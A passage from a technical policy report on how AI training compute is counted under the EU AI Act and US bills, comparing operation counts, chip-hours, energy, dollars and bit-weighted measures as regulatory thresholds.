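The guidelines are less clear about scoring. They exclude the operations used to train a reward model but do not mention those used to run one. Beam's developers ran a separate judge model on rollouts that had passed the automatic checks. The judge's verdicts affected what Beam learned, which suggests that the Commission's general rule would include the operations used to run the judge.

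Reinforcement learning could push Beam over the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Pre-training and the two shorter stages after it used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations by the 6PD formula with active parameters. The chips used for reinforcement learning could have done up to 5.7 × 10^25 operations in four weeks at their 16-bit peak. At an average utilisation of 5 percent, they would have brought Beam's total to 6.3 × 10^24. Above about 11 percent, the total would exceed the threshold. Both percentages fall within Denain and Wu's first range, and the developers list MFU figures for the earlier stages but not for reinforcement learning, so chip-hours alone can't show whether Beam exceeded the threshold.

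The Commission lets providers apply the hardware-based formula separately to periods with different numbers of chips and add up the results. In asynchronous training, it would make more sense to apply the formula separately to the chips that generate text and those that update the model, since the two groups run at the same time with very different utilisation.

### When generation is efficient

Generation can be faster than this. Patel and Singh note that the large matrix products outside attention become compute-bound when the batch is large enough. Reading a prompt is also compute-bound, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction between reading a prompt and generating text. A chatbot has to answer each user quickly, so it can't wait long to fill a batch. In training, no user is waiting, so developers can use larger batches.

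Processing input does not raise average hardware utilisation much if the model also generates a lot of text. For example, if a rollout has equal numbers of input tokens processed at 40 percent utilisation and output tokens generated at 5 percent, overall utilisation is about 9 percent.

Model design can help more. Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its cache is only 2.5 times as large. With texts of 4,096 tokens and no limit on batch size, the 70B model could reach about 28 percent of an H100's peak, compared with 10 percent for the 8B. In Beam, five of every six attention layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens, which reduces the cache for a text of 32,000 tokens by more than 80 percent.

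In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it checks four tokens per pass, the chip does about four times as many operations each time it reads the large model's parameters as it would when generating one token at a time. Wrong predictions add operations that produce no text, so the operation count per finished token rises even though the runtime can fall.

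These methods cannot remove the wait for a few very long answers, and reinforcement learning often also limits the batch size. *BatchGen* gives a typical size of 256 to 1,024 answers per step for the whole cluster. In tests before Beam's main run, adding more rollouts than the chips could handle only made each one slower.

Generating synthetic data with a fixed model uses chips more efficiently, because the developer can start a new text whenever one finishes and never has to wait for a model update. With texts that average 512 tokens in the cache, Llama 3 8B could in theory reach 45 percent of an H100's peak throughput. At that rate, 10^25 operations of text generation would take 6.2 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than the same number of pre-training operations at 40 percent of peak.

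## Does an operation count predict energy use?

A chip uses electricity to do arithmetic, move data and stay switched on. An operation count covers only the arithmetic, so two programs with the same count can use very different amounts of energy. On one small Nvidia computer, one model used 37 times as much energy per operation as another. The spread is much smaller in large training runs, where it comes mainly from the type of chip and the power chips draw while waiting.

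### The energy roofline

Choi, Bedard and colleagues (2013), in *A roofline model of energy*, extended the roofline model from time to energy:

energy = operations × energy per operation + bytes × energy per byte + constant power × runtime

The energy per operation is what the arithmetic units use for one addition or multiplication. The energy per byte is the energy used to move one byte to or from main memory. Constant power is the power the chip draws whatever it is doing, so the energy it adds doubles when a program runs twice as long.

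These energy terms are added together, unlike the arithmetic and transfer times in the original roofline, because moving a byte takes the same electricity whether or not the chip is calculating at that moment.

Energy therefore has its own turning point. If constant power is ignored, this is the intensity at which the chip uses as much energy on arithmetic as on moving data, and it equals the energy per byte divided by the energy per operation. The ridge point for time depends on memory bandwidth instead. Adding a second memory channel of the same kind doubles the bandwidth and halves the ridge point, but each byte still takes as much energy to move as before.

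Choi and colleagues estimate that on Nvidia's Fermi chips, from around 2010, an operation takes 25 picojoules and moving a byte takes 360. Arithmetic and data movement therefore use equal energy at 14.4 FLOP per byte, whereas the ridge point for time is 3.6. A program with an intensity of 8 FLOP per byte is compute-bound in time, but for each operation it uses 25 picojoules on arithmetic and 45 on moving data. Halving its memory traffic would not make it faster, but would reduce its energy use by 32 percent.

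Verhelst and colleagues point out that AI accelerators can also be compute-bound in time but memory-bound in energy. However, Choi and colleagues measured a desktop processor and a gaming GPU and found that this gap between time and energy did not really exist yet. Constant power, which a machine draws whatever operations it runs, lowers the number of operations per byte at which a program becomes compute-bound in energy, because memory-bound programs run longer and so use more of that power's energy. On those machines, running a program as fast as possible was usually also the best way to save energy.

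Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Pagoda*, found the opposite of the Fermi example on Nvidia's Jetson Orin AGX, a computer for robots, drones and similar devices that draws at most about 72 watts. They measured 3.86 picojoules per operation, 141 picojoules per byte and a constant power of 17.9 watts. The turning point for energy, including constant power, was 39.8 FLOP per byte, well below the ridge point of 89.4. The language model BERT fell between the two when it processed 64 texts at once, so memory limited its speed, but arithmetic used more energy than memory traffic.

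The 37-fold difference comes from the same tests. With one input at a time, BERT did 22.5 billion operations per joule, while an LSTM, a small, older type of language model, did 0.6 billion because it had to fetch nearly all its parameters for very little arithmetic. With 64 inputs at once, the LSTM reached 10.8 billion. These figures are a poor guide to data centres, because large training runs do much more arithmetic per byte fetched from memory than any of these tests, and the Jetson's memory is about a twentieth as fast as an H100's. But they show that the energy used per operation varies, even on a single chip.

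### Energy per operation and per byte on an A100

For a data-centre chip, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, list energy costs that other researchers measured on the A100 with small test programs:

| Activity on the A100 | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in the matrix units | 0.70 |
| One 16-bit operation outside the matrix units | 12.97 |
| One byte from the small memory next to the arithmetic units | 12.72 |
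| One byte from the large on-chip cache | 37.68 |
| One byte from main memory | 104.88 |

Moving a byte from main memory now takes less than a third of the energy it took on the Fermi chip. The energy per operation has fallen by a factor of 36, partly because the Fermi figure is for 64-bit numbers. Holtmann (2024) fitted the model of Choi and colleagues to modern GPUs and also found that both had fallen significantly. If we count only main-memory traffic, the A100's turning point for energy is 150 FLOP per byte, almost the same as its ridge point of 156.

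The next table applies these energy figures to the two calculations from the roofline section. The first multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, and the second multiplies a matrix of that size by a vector. The table assumes a constant power of 60 watts and ignores data movement inside the chip.

| | Two full matrices | Matrix and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | 134 million |
| Shortest runtime | 3.5 milliseconds | 0.067 milliseconds |
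| Energy for arithmetic | 770 millijoules | 0.09 |
| Energy for main memory traffic | 42 | 14.1 |
| Energy from constant power | 211 | 4.0 |
| Total energy | 1,023 | 18.2 |
| Energy per operation | 0.93 picojoules | 136 picojoules |
| Average power | 290 watts | 271 watts |

The memory-bound calculation uses 146 times as much energy per operation as the compute-bound one, so the operation count is a very poor guide to energy use in this pair of cases. Chip time is a good guide here because the memory-bound calculation also takes 156 times as long per operation, which makes the average power nearly the same.

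For the full matrices, with the 128 × 128 tiles from the roofline section, the chip does 64 operations for each byte it loads from the cache, and those loads add 0.59 picojoules per operation. The small memory next to the arithmetic units adds about 0.40 more if the program works through each tile in 64 × 64 pieces. This data movement inside the chip totals about 0.99 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.70 for the arithmetic itself. A multiplication that is clearly compute-bound in time can therefore use most of its energy to move data, nearly all of it over very short distances.

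With these energy figures, the A100 would draw about 600 watts at peak speed, above its rated 400 watts. A real chip would have to lower its clock speed. Larger tiles would also reduce the power draw, because they need fewer loads.

Energy use can fall when the operation count rises. In the A100 test of FlashAttention described earlier, reducing main memory traffic saves about 3.8 joules, at 105 picojoules per byte, while repeating the matrix product uses about 0.1 joules.

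Some arithmetic uses energy without adding to the operation count or the runtime. The matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, so when a model generates only a few texts at once, the chip fills the empty rows with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running Llama 3.1 8B executed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. The extra operations added no runtime because the chip was already waiting for memory. Multiplying zeros takes only about half as much energy as a normal operation, but the padding still accounted for up to a fifth of the energy beyond constant power.

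Karfakis and colleagues predict the energy use of whole training steps by adding up all these contributions. Their average error was 4.4 percent for 43 runs on one A100 and 3.0 percent for 27 runs on two to eight A100s. They did not fit the equation to any language-model measurements, so these results are strong evidence that it is right in principle. But using it requires knowing the runtime and the traffic at every level of memory, which an operation count doesn't include.

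### Power while chips wait

Low utilisation increases the energy a run uses because chips draw power while they wait. A chip waiting for data from other chips keeps its clock running, refreshes its memory and runs the program that exchanges the data.

Fernandez and colleagues also measured power in their experiment with up to 2,048 H100s. Speed per chip fell by 37 percent, but power per chip fell by only about 6 percent, from roughly 660 to 620 watts. The same operations therefore took about 50 percent more energy and 59 percent more chip-hours. Scaling energy with operations would have missed this increase, while scaling it with chip-hours would have given an estimate about 6 percent too high.

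Longer pauses do save power. Meta's report on Llama 3 says that when tens of thousands of chips stop together, for example to save the model's state, the data centre's power changes by tens of megawatts at once. Chip-hours are therefore an imperfect guide to energy use too. Among the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured, some with almost equal runtimes differed by a factor of up to 6.6 in energy per chip. This is nearly the ratio between the power drawn by a fully loaded chip (400 watts) and an idle one (60 watts).

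Those runs include both training and text generation, on models of very different sizes, which explains some of the spread. A long pre-training run repeats nearly the same step for weeks, so its average power should be much steadier. Runs with a lot of reinforcement learning fall in between, since some chips may be nearly idle while the last few answers finish generating.

Rated power usually overestimates average power draw. Latif and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, tested a server with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts. The highest draw they saw during training was about 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below the rating, although the GPUs were almost fully busy by the standard monitoring measure.

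Operators can also cap the power of each chip, which makes it lower its clock speed and voltage. The energy needed to switch a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10 percent saves 19 percent of the switching energy. But the program takes longer, which increases the energy used by parts that draw constant power. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (McDonald et al., 2022) reports that capping V100s at 150 watts instead of 250 while training BERT cut energy by about 14 percent and increased training time by about 7 percent. The cap therefore raised chip-hours and lowered energy use without changing the operation count.

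Slowing a chip too much wastes energy. At its default setting, the Jetson in the *Pagoda* tests took 1.9 seconds to run BERT on 32 inputs and drew 62 watts, so it used 119 joules. At a much slower setting, it drew 16 watts but took 16.7 seconds, so it used 260 joules. Of the 96 settings that Prashanthi and colleagues tried, the one with the highest peak efficiency ran the GPU at about half its top clock rate and the memory at about two thirds of its top rate.

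### Llama 3.1 405B in gigawatt-hours

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives a rated power of 700 watts per H100. At that power, the 30.8 million chip-hours used to train the 405B model come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the chips did about 0.49 trillion operations per joule. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak and rated power would do 1.41 trillion. The first figure is 35 percent of the second, which matches the run's average utilisation because both figures assume 700 watts.

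*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) divides peak speed by rated power in this way to estimate the energy needed to run trained models. It considers the method accurate enough for trends and rough approximations. For this training run, the method would give 7.5 gigawatt-hours, about a third of the figure from chip-hours.

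The chips are only part of the server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory, network adapters and fans. The highest server power draw that Latif and colleagues measured works out to 1.05 kilowatts per H100. Data centres also use electricity for cooling and lose some in power supply. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity for the whole site divided by the electricity for the computers. A PUE of 1.1 means the site uses 10 percent more electricity than its computers do.

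| What the estimate covers | Assumption | Energy (gigawatt-hours) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, if they always ran at peak speed | 700 watts per chip | 7.5 | 1.41 |
| Chips, for the hours Meta reports | 700 watts per chip | 21.6 | 0.49 |
| Whole servers | 1.05 kilowatts per chip | 32.4 | 0.33 |
| Servers, cooling and power losses | PUE of 1.1 | 35.6 | 0.30 |
| Servers, cooling and power losses | PUE of 1.2 | 38.9 | 0.27 |

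The server figures are probably somewhat high because they use the maximum draw for the whole run, but they leave out separate network switches and storage. The 1.2 kilowatts per chip in the first section's example would give 37 gigawatt-hours, within the range of the last two rows.

The chips alone would use 19.1 gigawatt-hours instead of 21.6 if they averaged 620 watts, as in the largest test by Fernandez and colleagues. That correction is much smaller than the difference between counting only the chips and counting the whole site, which can easily make two honest estimates for the same run differ by a factor of 1.8.

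### Less energy for the same total each year

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of about 1.34 per year. At equal utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations therefore uses 25 percent less energy each year and 77 percent less after five years. If the trend continued for about eight years, a run at the American threshold would use as much electricity as a run at the European threshold uses now.

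Individual chips show a similar improvement. At its 16-bit peak and rated power, the A100 performs 0.78 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.41 trillion for the H100, which came out about two years later. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 operations take 8.9 gigawatt-hours on A100s and 4.9 on H100s, counting only the energy the chips use. Narrower number formats can reduce energy use further.

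The year of a run is not enough to estimate its energy use, because developers keep older chips in service for years. The largest runs can also use more electricity even as efficiency improves. If each year their operation counts grow fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates, and efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34, their energy use rises about 3.7-fold.

Software and memory can also change the energy used for a given number of operations. Karfakis and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 70B on 64 A100s and doubled each chip's memory. This saved at most 6 percent of the energy if the developer kept the old settings, but 28 percent if the developer used the extra memory to avoid recomputation and divide each layer among fewer chips. The Commission's operation count would be the same in every case.

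### Estimating emissions from operation counts

*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used such conversions to estimate the emissions from training 5,227 popular models hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The estimated total was about 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, plus or minus 24,000, including 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B.

Where developers had published chip-hours or similar details, Wang and colleagues used them. For many other models they had only an operation count, often from 6PD, and for some only the number of parameters. Their general formula is:

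emissions = operations × (chip power / chip speed) × PUE × allowance for lost time × emissions per kilowatt-hour

Utilisation cancels out of the formula because the derivation multiplies both the chip's power and its speed by it. This would be correct if a chip at 40 percent utilisation drew 40 percent of its full power, but the H100 measurements by Fernandez and colleagues contradict that. The allowance for lost time then has to account for the difference.

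A more realistic calculation in the paper's appendix keeps the H100's power at 600 watts and assumes 45 percent utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 14.2 gigawatt-hours for the chips, whereas the general formula gives 6.4 before any allowance for lost time. The appendix then adds 20 percent for processors and memory and 350 watts per server, and applies a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2.

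Wang and colleagues also multiply the operation count of mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to account for the time and energy that chips lose while exchanging tokens. The models do not perform 50 percent more operations than the formula predicts, so even a method built on operation counts has to adjust those counts to get a sensible energy figure.

Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82 percent were within a factor of three. That would be respectable accuracy for such a simple method if the disclosed values were measurements, but many probably are not. Only 15 of the 5,227 models came with a figure for electricity use.

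For Llama 3.1 405B, two calculations agree by accident. Meta disclosed emissions of 8,930 tonnes, only 9 percent more than the estimate. That corresponds to 21.6 gigawatt-hours at 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and according to its model card, the power figure is the peak capacity per GPU. Applying the appendix's settings to 3.8 × 10^25 operations gives almost the same energy use, 21.7 gigawatt-hours. But the second figure includes servers and cooling and assumes 45 percent utilisation, whereas the run averaged about 35 percent. With Meta's actual chip-hours, the same settings would give 28 gigawatt-hours.

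In another test, Wang and colleagues took models with detailed records and hid everything except the operation count, the type of chip and the electricity grid. The median error of the estimates was 57 percent, and a tenth were off by more than 120 percent. The median error rose to 99 percent when they used only the number of parameters instead of the operation count. An operation count therefore clearly helps, but for a single model it gives little more than the order of magnitude.

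Wang and colleagues attribute 66 percent of the uncertainty to the operation counts and 27 percent to hardware and data centres. These shares follow almost directly from the errors they assumed, which were 30 percent for operations, 20 percent for hardware and 10 percent for the grid. Squaring each error and dividing by the sum of the squares gives shares of 64, 29 and 7 percent. The shares therefore give little reason to think that better counts would solve most of the problem. With the JRC's range of 20 to 60 percent for utilisation, hardware would probably be the larger source of uncertainty.

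Their regression across models is more informative, although many of its emissions figures are estimates. A tenfold increase in operations was associated with a 6.7-fold increase in emissions. For the same operation count and electricity grid, models trained on the H100 and related chips had 56 percent lower emissions than models trained on the A100 and related chips. Fine-tuned models had about 64 percent higher emissions per operation than models trained from scratch, probably because developers often fine-tune on small, less efficient systems.

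The paper's emission factors appear to be in the wrong unit. The paper gives an average of 0.14 tonnes per 10^18 operations for models trained from scratch, which would mean Llama 3.1 405B emitted more than five million tonnes. An average of 0.14 kilograms would be consistent with the paper's own totals.

### Energy figures under the AI Act

Annex XI of the AI Act lets providers estimate energy consumption from the computational resources used when the actual figure is unknown, but it does not specify a method. It gives the number of floating-point operations as an example of such resources, so a provider could reasonably start from its operation count alone.

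For Llama 3.1 405B, this could produce any of the figures in the energy table, from 7.5 to 38.9 gigawatt-hours. Annex XI does not say whether the estimate should cover chips, servers or the whole data centre, and it sets no margin of error. The Commission's 30 percent margin applies to the operation count, so a provider could stay within it and still report an energy estimate that is wrong by a factor of several.

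An energy estimate based on the operation count is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because the Commission excludes some work from the count. A provider may also assume the utilisation its engineers measured while training ran smoothly, which leaves out the hours that chips spent on restarts.

Text generation adds to the error. In the previous section's example, writing a trillion tokens and training on them took 8 × 10^23 operations and 1.54 million H100-hours. If the provider estimates energy from the operation count, assuming 40 percent utilisation and 700 watts throughout, it will report 0.39 gigawatt-hours for the chips. At 700 watts, the chips would actually use 1.08 gigawatt-hours. Even if they drew half that power while generating text, the total would be 0.69 gigawatt-hours, still 75 percent more than reported.

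Providers can avoid most of this by starting from chip-hours, which Annex XI appears to allow, since it lists training time alongside the number of operations. They would still need to know the average power. A company that owns its data centre can get this figure from its meters, but one that rents chips from a cloud company may have to ask for it or use the rated power instead.

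## Would another unit track hardware use better?

If chip-hours give a better energy estimate than operations do, a law could set its threshold in chip-hours. It could also use dollars, kilowatt-hours, or an operation count that gives more weight to wider numbers. Several of these units would track hardware use more closely than a plain operation count, but most would make a worse threshold because the hardware needed to train a given model keeps shrinking.

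### Chip-hours

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Meta lists chip-hours on its model cards. The figure includes restarts, recomputation and time spent waiting for data, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of utilisation.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could check declared totals against cloud companies' records. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks has probably done a large training run. The records give only an upper limit on the computation used for that run, since the customer may have trained several models or run finished ones. They would also be incomplete if a developer split the work among several cloud companies or bought training text generated by another company's model. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from foreign governments or voluntary cooperation.

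The bigger problem is that newer chips do far more operations per hour than older ones. Suppose a law set the threshold at 7 million chip-hours, which is what 10^25 operations take on H100s with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation. At the same utilisation, a developer using A100s would reach the threshold after about 3 × 10^24 operations, while one using Rubin chips and 4-bit numbers could do 3.5 × 10^26, more than a hundred times as many.

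Multiplying chip-hours by peak throughput partly corrects for this. The result is the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed, which is the Commission's hardware formula without the utilisation term. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 1.1 × 10^26, almost three times the 3.8 × 10^25 from 6PD. A regulator could calculate it from the bill for the chip-hours and the chip's datasheet, and a developer could not lower it by understating utilisation.

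However, someone has to choose which peak to use. For the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 with the 16-bit peak, which is below the EU's threshold, and 1.9 × 10^25 with the 8-bit peak, which is above it. The total also rises when the software is inefficient, so two developers could train the same model on the same chips and only one of them would exceed the threshold.

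### Operations weighted by bits

American export controls on chips largely avoid the choice of format. Their measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the format. For the H100:

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

TPP rates a chip, but a law could weight training totals the same way, by multiplying each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it uses. In one hour at full speed, an H100 does 3.6 × 10^18 operations with 16-bit numbers or 7.1 × 10^18 with 8-bit numbers. The plain count doubles with 8-bit numbers, while the weighted total is 5.7 × 10^19 in both cases.

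Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length, so it gives the same figure at every precision only if halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 for 16-bit floating-point operations but 140,000 for 8-bit and 4-bit, and the B300 has 36,000 for 8-bit but 54,000 for 4-bit. For 8-bit integer operations, Rubin's TPP falls to about 2,000.

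A regulator could also apply the weighting to chip-hours by multiplying each chip-hour by the chip's TPP and dividing by the H100's. The total, in H100-hours, would adjust for newer chips. The table compares these units for five ways of doing the same 10^25 operations. The fourth column uses the peak for each row's format.

| Chip, format and utilisation | Bit-weighted operations | Chip-hours (millions) | Chip-hours × peak | H100-hours by TPP (millions) |
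|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.0 |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% | 8 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 |
| H100, 16-bit, 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 14.0 | 5 × 10^25 | 14.0 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.0 |
| B200, 4-bit, 40% | 4 × 10^25 | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.8 |

Bit-weighted operations are proportional to H100-hours in every row except the third, where utilisation differs. Weighting by bits therefore corrects for the number format but not for idle chips.

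Correcting for number format but not utilisation can make an operation count track hardware use less closely. Llama 3.1 405B took 11.6 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's main training stage and also 11.6 times as many chip-hours, on chips with the same peak speed. If operations are weighted by bit width, with DeepSeek's counted as 8-bit and Meta's as 16-bit, the ratio of operations rises to 23. The plain count matches chip-hours better here because DeepSeek's lower utilisation happened to cancel out the speed advantage of its narrower format. Low utilisation and narrow formats may well occur together again, since faster arithmetic makes it harder to keep a chip supplied with data.

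### Dollars

Like New York's early bill, California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold that required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not have fallen below the threshold by negotiating a discount or using its own chips.

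A cost calculated this way is chip-hours multiplied by a price. DeepSeek calculated the widely quoted figure of about $6 million for V3 by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s in 16-bit would cost $140 million at 40 percent utilisation and $94 million at 60 percent. Under a law that requires both conditions, the more efficient developer would be exempt even though its model took as many operations. The less efficient one would also be exempt if the price fell to $1.40.

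Dollars track hardware use better than operations do for the two developers at the end of the section on large training runs, one below the EU threshold at 20 percent utilisation and the other above it at 60 percent. At $2 per chip-hour, the first would pay $22 million and the second $11 million, so a $15 million threshold would cover only the first, while the EU threshold covers only the second. Erben and colleagues write that cost and compute thresholds "ultimately measure the same thing", which is roughly true when utilisation and prices are stable.

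A threshold in dollars also adjusts for better chips to some extent, because an hour on a newer chip usually costs more. But the price per operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 per year, according to the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. They put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, so $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26. After five more years at that rate, it would buy 6.4 × 10^26. New York's original cost condition would then have exempted most models just above 10^26.

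It is also unclear what a measure of cost should include. Erben and colleagues mention salaries and experiments, which aren't part of a run's chip-hours. Casper and colleagues point out that text written by people is expensive but takes no computing, whereas text written by a model is cheap but takes a lot. They therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Under SB 1047 and New York's early bill, by contrast, a developer had to exceed both.

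Cost has one practical advantage over every other unit here. A developer that buys text from another company's model can read the cost from its invoice, even if it doesn't know how many operations or chip-hours the text took to generate.

### Electricity and memory traffic

A meter can record electricity use directly, without a formula for operations or an assumption about utilisation. But it normally measures a building or a group of servers, so the operator has to work out one model's share of the total. The figure also depends on the cooling and the power the chips draw while idle. A developer could lower the figure by moving the same run to a more efficient site.

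An energy threshold would go out of date about as fast as a dollar threshold, because energy efficiency is improving at almost the same rate as prices are falling.

Erben and colleagues see electricity as a cross-check. A regulator could infer chip-hours from a developer's energy use and compare the result with the declared operations, but would need to know what the meter covers. For example, the earlier estimate of 35.6 gigawatt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B includes servers and cooling. Dividing it by the H100's rated 700 watts would give 51 million chip-hours instead of 31 million.

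Counting bytes moved would help measure the memory-bound work that operation counts miss. But byte counts are a poor guide to how long compute-bound work takes, and they depend on the chip's design. Groq's chip has no separate main memory, so its count would be almost zero under a law that measured main-memory traffic.

Different chip designs have different bottlenecks, so it may make sense to track several figures. Someone forecasting the supply of computing could keep a profile for each kind of chip, listing its usual bottleneck and the share of peak speed it reaches in practice.

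The American export rules already consider memory bandwidth alongside total processing performance (TPP), to a limited extent. One of their tests requires a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI300X, with a TPP of 20,920 and a bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second, meets both conditions, and Nvidia's B200 meets neither. The bandwidth condition matters because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory.

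Even so, both conditions describe what a chip can do, not what it did during a run. The MI300X has a TPP about a third higher than the H100's, but it was slower at 16-bit matrix multiplication in the benchmark that Patel and Singh cite. Legislators who based a threshold for training runs on several hardware figures would also have to decide how much weight to give each one, and the right weights would change with every new chip design. The figures are better suited to developers' reports than to a single legal threshold.

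### Two estimates and itemised accounts

Under the JRC study's proposal, the geometric mean of a model's two estimated operation totals (the square root of their product) would decide whether the model crosses the threshold. If one total is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower total.

Averaging makes sense if both figures are imperfect estimates of the same quantity, but less so if they differ because the chips did extra work, such as recomputation. The mean then matches neither the number of operations the model needs nor the number the chips executed. Erben and colleagues call it the more conservative choice, but it is always lower than the higher estimate. A provider with estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 would have a mean of 9.5 × 10^24 and stay below the EU threshold.

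Comparing the estimates is more useful than averaging them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider broke the rules. That limit is cautious, but the gap between the two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B, which is probably "Model H", is within a few percent of it because utilisation is assumed to be 50 percent. A provider could come under suspicion simply because its chips ran slowly.

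If regulators had to choose one method, Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware-based one. It is simple, it applies to any training technique, and developers don't have to reveal their model's design or the size of its training data. But it can't separate programs that share a chip, so it works better for a rule that counts everything than for one with many exemptions. It also converts chip-hours into operations using an uncertain utilisation figure, so the chip-hours themselves would be a better measure of hardware use.

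Casper and colleagues would keep operations as the unit but bring the count closer to what the hardware performs. Their first principle is to count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including recomputation, abandoned versions of the model and multiplications by zero that the chips carry out. The JRC study leaves out abandoned versions and counts only operations on non-zero parameters. Casper and colleagues consider such exclusions loopholes. They are particularly concerned about distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, because a developer could leave the large model's training out of the total.

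Counting operations on padding zeros could make a large difference for text generation. An A100 that writes one text at a time needs at most 0.6 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. With the maximum 64-fold padding that Karfakis and colleagues found, the executed operations come to about 41 percent of peak. That is similar to ordinary pre-training, so a count of executed operations would track chip time quite well. With larger batches, the chip fills fewer rows with zeros and the effect shrinks.

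Two other principles would make the total track hardware use less closely. One would let developers leave out resources that are openly available for free. The other would let them leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, even though the purpose of the work doesn't change how long it occupies the chips. Casper and colleagues include the second exemption so that the law doesn't discourage safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against it because safety training is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities.

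Casper and colleagues also propose an itemised report that gives the calculation, the cost and the computing for each activity. This may be their most practical idea for anyone interested in hardware. If developers added the type of chip, the number format and the chip-hours to each item, a reader could see, for example, that text generation accounted for a quarter of the operations but most of the machine time. Erben and colleagues already want providers to give the number and type of chips, the duration and the expected utilisation when they notify the Commission. The threshold could still be set in operations, with the hardware figures included in the report.

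### The dispute over operation counts

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that operation counts are the best first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. A developer can also estimate chip-hours in advance, but that estimate depends on utilisation, which the developer may not know until the run is under way.

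Heim and Koessler do not think the exact counting method matters much, because the compute totals of the largest runs grow about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 1.4-fold error equals about three months of growth, and a threefold error equals nine to ten months. This is a good argument for a rough filter, but it doesn't help a developer with one estimate above the threshold and one below it.

They would also count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent. That was reasonable in 2024, but for Beam it would leave out reinforcement learning, which may have taken more than twice as many chip-hours as pre-training.

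Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Her objections include that the laws don't specify how to count mixture-of-experts models or whether to use theoretical or measured operations, and that theoretical counts ignore memory access. Measurements of real programs strongly support her point about memory access. The Commission's guidelines have since answered some of the counting questions for the EU, but New York's definition still leaves several open.

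Hooker also objects to using the same threshold for integer and floating-point operations, because models trained with less precise numbers usually perform worse. Weighting the count by bits would address both this concern about capability and the one about chip time, because narrow formats, which are less precise and faster, would count for less. Erben and colleagues, however, consider the difference in capability marginal.

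Her main objections are about risk. Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Developers can also improve a model after training with few or no additional training operations, and safety training can make a model much less dangerous than another with the same operation count. These problems would remain if the law counted chip-hours or kilowatt-hours, since a small model that outperforms a large one generally uses fewer of those too.

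Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents what the laws use the thresholds for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and want model evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker would replace the fixed number with an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models. Setting a chip-hour threshold by percentile could also keep it from going out of date, but a developer might not know before training whether its model would be in the top group.

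Hooker criticises counting operations but makes one of the best arguments for it. She notes that the number of operations stays the same whatever chips a developer uses, whereas a rule based on the number of chips would let through larger and larger models as chips improve. That is an advantage for a law about models. A developer can't get below 10^25 by buying Rubin chips, and a slow network that keeps its A100s waiting won't push it over the threshold. But because the count is the same in both cases, a regulator can't tell from it that the Rubin cluster was busy for 200,000 chip-hours and the A100 cluster for more than 22 million.
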